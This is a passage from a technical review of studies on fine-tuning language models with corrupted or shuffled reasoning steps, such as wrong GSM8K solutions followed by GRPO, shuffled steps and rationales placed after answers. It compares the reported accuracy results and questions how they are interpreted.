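The program recalculates everything after the error, so the later lines follow from the mistake, as they did with dynamic noise in the addition traces. Misra and colleagues placed the error in either the first or the last equation. Corrupted solutions paired wrong steps with the wrong answer they lead to, wrong steps with the right answer, or right steps with a wrong answer. The share of corrupted solutions ranged from 10 to 100 percent. With one uncorrupted training set for comparison, this makes 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 + 1 = 361 settings.

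A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. After fine-tuning on correct solutions, the model solved 43.61 percent of the test problems. When every solution was corrupted, the average fell to 13.80 percent. Errors in the first equation lowered the solve rate more than errors in the last, as we would expect if the model learns from each wrong line.

The average of 13.80 percent overstates the harm from wrong steps because it includes the models trained on right steps with a wrong answer. That combination did the most damage, and wrong steps with the right answer did the least. The scoring program checks only the final number, so a model could solve a problem correctly, report a different number as it had learned to do in training, and get no credit.

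Misra and colleagues then trained every model with GRPO on the original GSM8K problems, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy returned to about 60 percent at every level of corruption, close to the 60.71 percent for the model first trained on correct solutions. The worst of the 360 corrupted settings ended only 1.83 points lower. A model's accuracy before GRPO essentially did not predict its accuracy afterwards.

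### Eight wrong sums

If the correctness of the solutions doesn't matter when GRPO follows, perhaps their subject doesn't either. To test this, Misra and colleagues replaced the solutions with sums of two numbers. Each example had three lines: a question, a working step and an answer. In the incorrect version, all three numbers were random, so one example asks for 655 + 115 and gives 26 as the answer.

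| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Thousands of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30% |

The errors themselves don't seem to have helped. With 16 to 256 examples, correct and wrong sums gave similar results, and the best result with correct sums was 69.82 percent. The result with eight correct sums is the exception, and with so few examples it may depend on which sums the model saw or on chance during GRPO.

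Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns the layout of a solution (form) from fine-tuning and discovers the reasoning that leads to right answers (function) through reinforcement learning. The claim about form is convincing, at least for the short examples. An example such as "655 + 115 = 26" can't teach a model arithmetic, but it can teach it to write some working and then put its answer where the scoring program reads it. Without any examples, the model trained with GRPO produced badly formatted solutions. It could still solve 80.1 percent of the problems when it had 32 attempts at each, so it was more unreliable than incapable.

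It is less clear why the sums worked better than thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions ties the model to one way of working and leaves GRPO less to explore. But the two training sets differ in both the number and content of their examples, and the experiments don't include a model trained on eight full solutions.

It is doubtful that reinforcement learning discovers the reasoning, because the model had already seen a lot of it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the model family, lists the GSM8K training problems and 6.48 billion tokens of synthetic math from TinyGSM-MIND among the mid-training data. According to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*, this model's mid-training used one sample of 50 billion tokens. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the sample contained the whole math collection and was about one-fifth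 math.

The model had already been trained on the GSM8K training set before Misra and colleagues trained it on corrupted versions, and it solved 22 percent of the test problems on a single attempt before any of their training. GRPO may therefore have restored a skill that the corrupted solutions had suppressed, rather than taught the model to reason after training on bad solutions. That would still be a useful result for anyone training such a model.

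Misra and colleagues also scored only the answers after GRPO, so they don't show that the corrupted steps went away. In the maze experiments, GRPO made one model almost perfect even though the model never wrote a valid trace. A one-billion-parameter model probably can't solve most multi-step word problems without writing useful steps, so its steps very likely improved, but someone would need to check them.

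They acknowledge that one small model and one dataset are a narrow basis, and expect larger models to need even less help with form. This is plausible, though larger models have usually also learned more in pretraining. A better test of the split between form and function would use kinds of problems absent from the model's training data.

### Wrong digits and misplaced steps

Corruption could matter more when problems are harder and solutions are much longer. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions to competition-level math problems, written by a reasoning model that often checks its work or tries another approach. They then corrupted the solutions in several ways and trained a new copy of Qwen on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four math benchmarks.

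| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted except the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the logical structure of a long solution matters, while the content of its individual steps hardly does. The small loss from wrong answers supports this less than it seems to, because a long solution can be mostly right and still end in a wrong answer, so this corruption was mild. The loss is also hard to measure, since 2.5 of its 3.2 points come from a difference of three problems on the 30-problem AIME 2024 exam.

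The results with random digits resemble those for addition with static noise, and the same explanation applies. When 70 percent of the digits are replaced, the right digit is still the most common one, but when all of them are replaced, no digit is more common than the others. Training on solutions with every digit replaced lowered the model's score on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, from 84.8 percent to 5.4 percent. So a pretrained model that can already calculate can still learn to write digits at random.

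Replacing steps with steps from other problems changes a solution's content as well as its structure, and does so more thoroughly than changing digits. Each borrowed step was correct in its original problem but irrelevant to the new one. Shuffling keeps all the content, yet it eliminated the entire gain from training on correct solutions. After training on fully shuffled solutions, the model began more than 92 percent of its responses with words like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, which suggests it had learned what steps look like but not when to use them.

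The claim that structure matters more than content differs from the claim that fine-tuning teaches form. Misra and colleagues use "form" to mean a layout that eight meaningless sums can convey. Li and colleagues use "structure" to mean that each step should follow from the ones before it, which is much closer to step execution. A model trained on shuffled solutions has the layout but lacks the connections between steps.

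Training on correct solutions also did not always improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on short, conventional solutions from an existing dataset, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 84.8 to 70.4 percent. This may explain part of the loss after deleting steps, since only a short write-up was left. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 solutions of mixed quality scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 43.3 percent when trained on only the 421 with right answers. However, the filter had removed many long solutions to hard problems, so the smaller set was also easier. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on solutions written by a model can help more than training on correct ones written by people, even if the model-written solutions reach wrong answers, possibly because they are closer to what the model being trained would write itself.

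Some evidence here also suggests that fine-tuning drew out existing abilities. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the original ones on Olympiad problems and found that one attempt by a fine-tuned model did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the original. Models that rarely succeeded even in several attempts before fine-tuning, such as Llama-3.1-8B, gained little from it.

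Some of the test problems may also have appeared in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, reports that the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from the first part of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Rationales that come after the answer

Shuffled steps do much less harm if the model doesn't have to write them before it answers. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, had a larger model explain the answers to multiple-choice questions that need common sense or elementary science. They then fine-tuned three small models on the answers, with the explanations placed either before or after them. In the shuffled versions, they put the words of each explanation in random order. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2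 on three sets of questions.

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

An explanation that comes after the answer can't provide steps toward it. The improvement over answer-only training must therefore come from what the model learned while training on the explanations. Shuffling the tokens in each explanation hardly affected this benefit. Neither did cutting each explanation from an average of about 36 tokens to the 15 with the most influence on the answer. But the tokens had to be relevant, since accuracy was about the same as with no explanation when Wadhwa and colleagues used words that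 were merely similar in meaning to the answer.

Placing the same shuffled words before the answer severely reduced accuracy. On QuaRel, where each question has two options, accuracy fell well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Poor reasoning would not normally do worse than guessing, so the models probably often failed to give a usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues describe this kind of failure in a related test. When they replaced many of the words before the answer with a mask symbol, the models tended to write long runs of masks, often until they reached the length limit.

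Placing up to about 11 meaningless tokens before the answer improved GPT-2's accuracy, but never to the level it reached with real explanations. The additional computation from extra tokens may therefore account for some of the benefit of writing an explanation before the answer, but not all of it.

These questions typically depend on one or two facts, such as that bodybuilders are stronger than nerds and so can throw a ball faster. A model can often recall such a fact in a single pass, so it does not need to write the fact down first. In the example Wadhwa and colleagues print, the explanation begins with the answer, so a model that writes it must choose an answer before giving any reasons. The advantage of answering first is unlikely to carry over to long calculations. On the longer iGSM problems, models trained without steps did far worse than models that wrote them.

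### Questions that don't need the steps

Wrong steps before the answer should also do little harm if the model can answer without them. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tests this with questions whose answers are in an accompanying text. In a typical example, the text lists one person's jobs with dates, and the question asks where else that person worked while employed at a certain university. The first step classifies the question (here, one job falls during another), and the second quotes the relevant fact. In the corrupted version, both steps are wrong but the final answer is right.

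The table gives the percentage of right answers. The last column shows how often the models quoted the right facts, first after training on correct traces and then after training on wrong ones.

| Questions and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Right facts quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 79.0 / 56.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 79.4 / 73.6 |
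| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 / 75.5 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 40.6 / 52.5 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 21.4 / 43.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 24.7 / 0 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 24.7 / 0 |

The bAbI questions are short reading puzzles, and training on answers alone was enough to get nearly all of them right. The models trained on correct traces also did well, although they quoted all the right facts only a quarter of the time, so they must have reached many of their answers directly. Multi-step arithmetic is harder to answer directly, which helps explain why wrong steps reduced accuracy so much more in OLMo-2-1B before GRPO.

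Even so, wrong traces gave lower accuracy than correct traces in four of the seven comparisons: both Llama models on MARCO (real search queries), the larger one on CoTemp, and the smaller one on bAbI. In the other three, wrong traces gave higher accuracy.

Correct traces may have done badly on CoTemp partly because their first step, classifying the question, was harder than answering it. After training on correct traces, the two small models classified the question correctly only 47 and 39 percent of the time, so they often wrote a wrong step before they answered.

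The wrong traces may have been more useful than their name suggests. On MARCO, the models trained to quote wrong passages quoted the right one more often than the models trained to quote right passages. Either the check for quoted facts was lenient or many of the supposedly wrong passages contained the relevant information.

Bhambri and colleagues also found no significant link between correct answers and correct traces in the two small models trained on wrong traces. We should expect this of models that learned to give correct answers after wrong steps. The result doesn't show whether models trained on correct traces use them.
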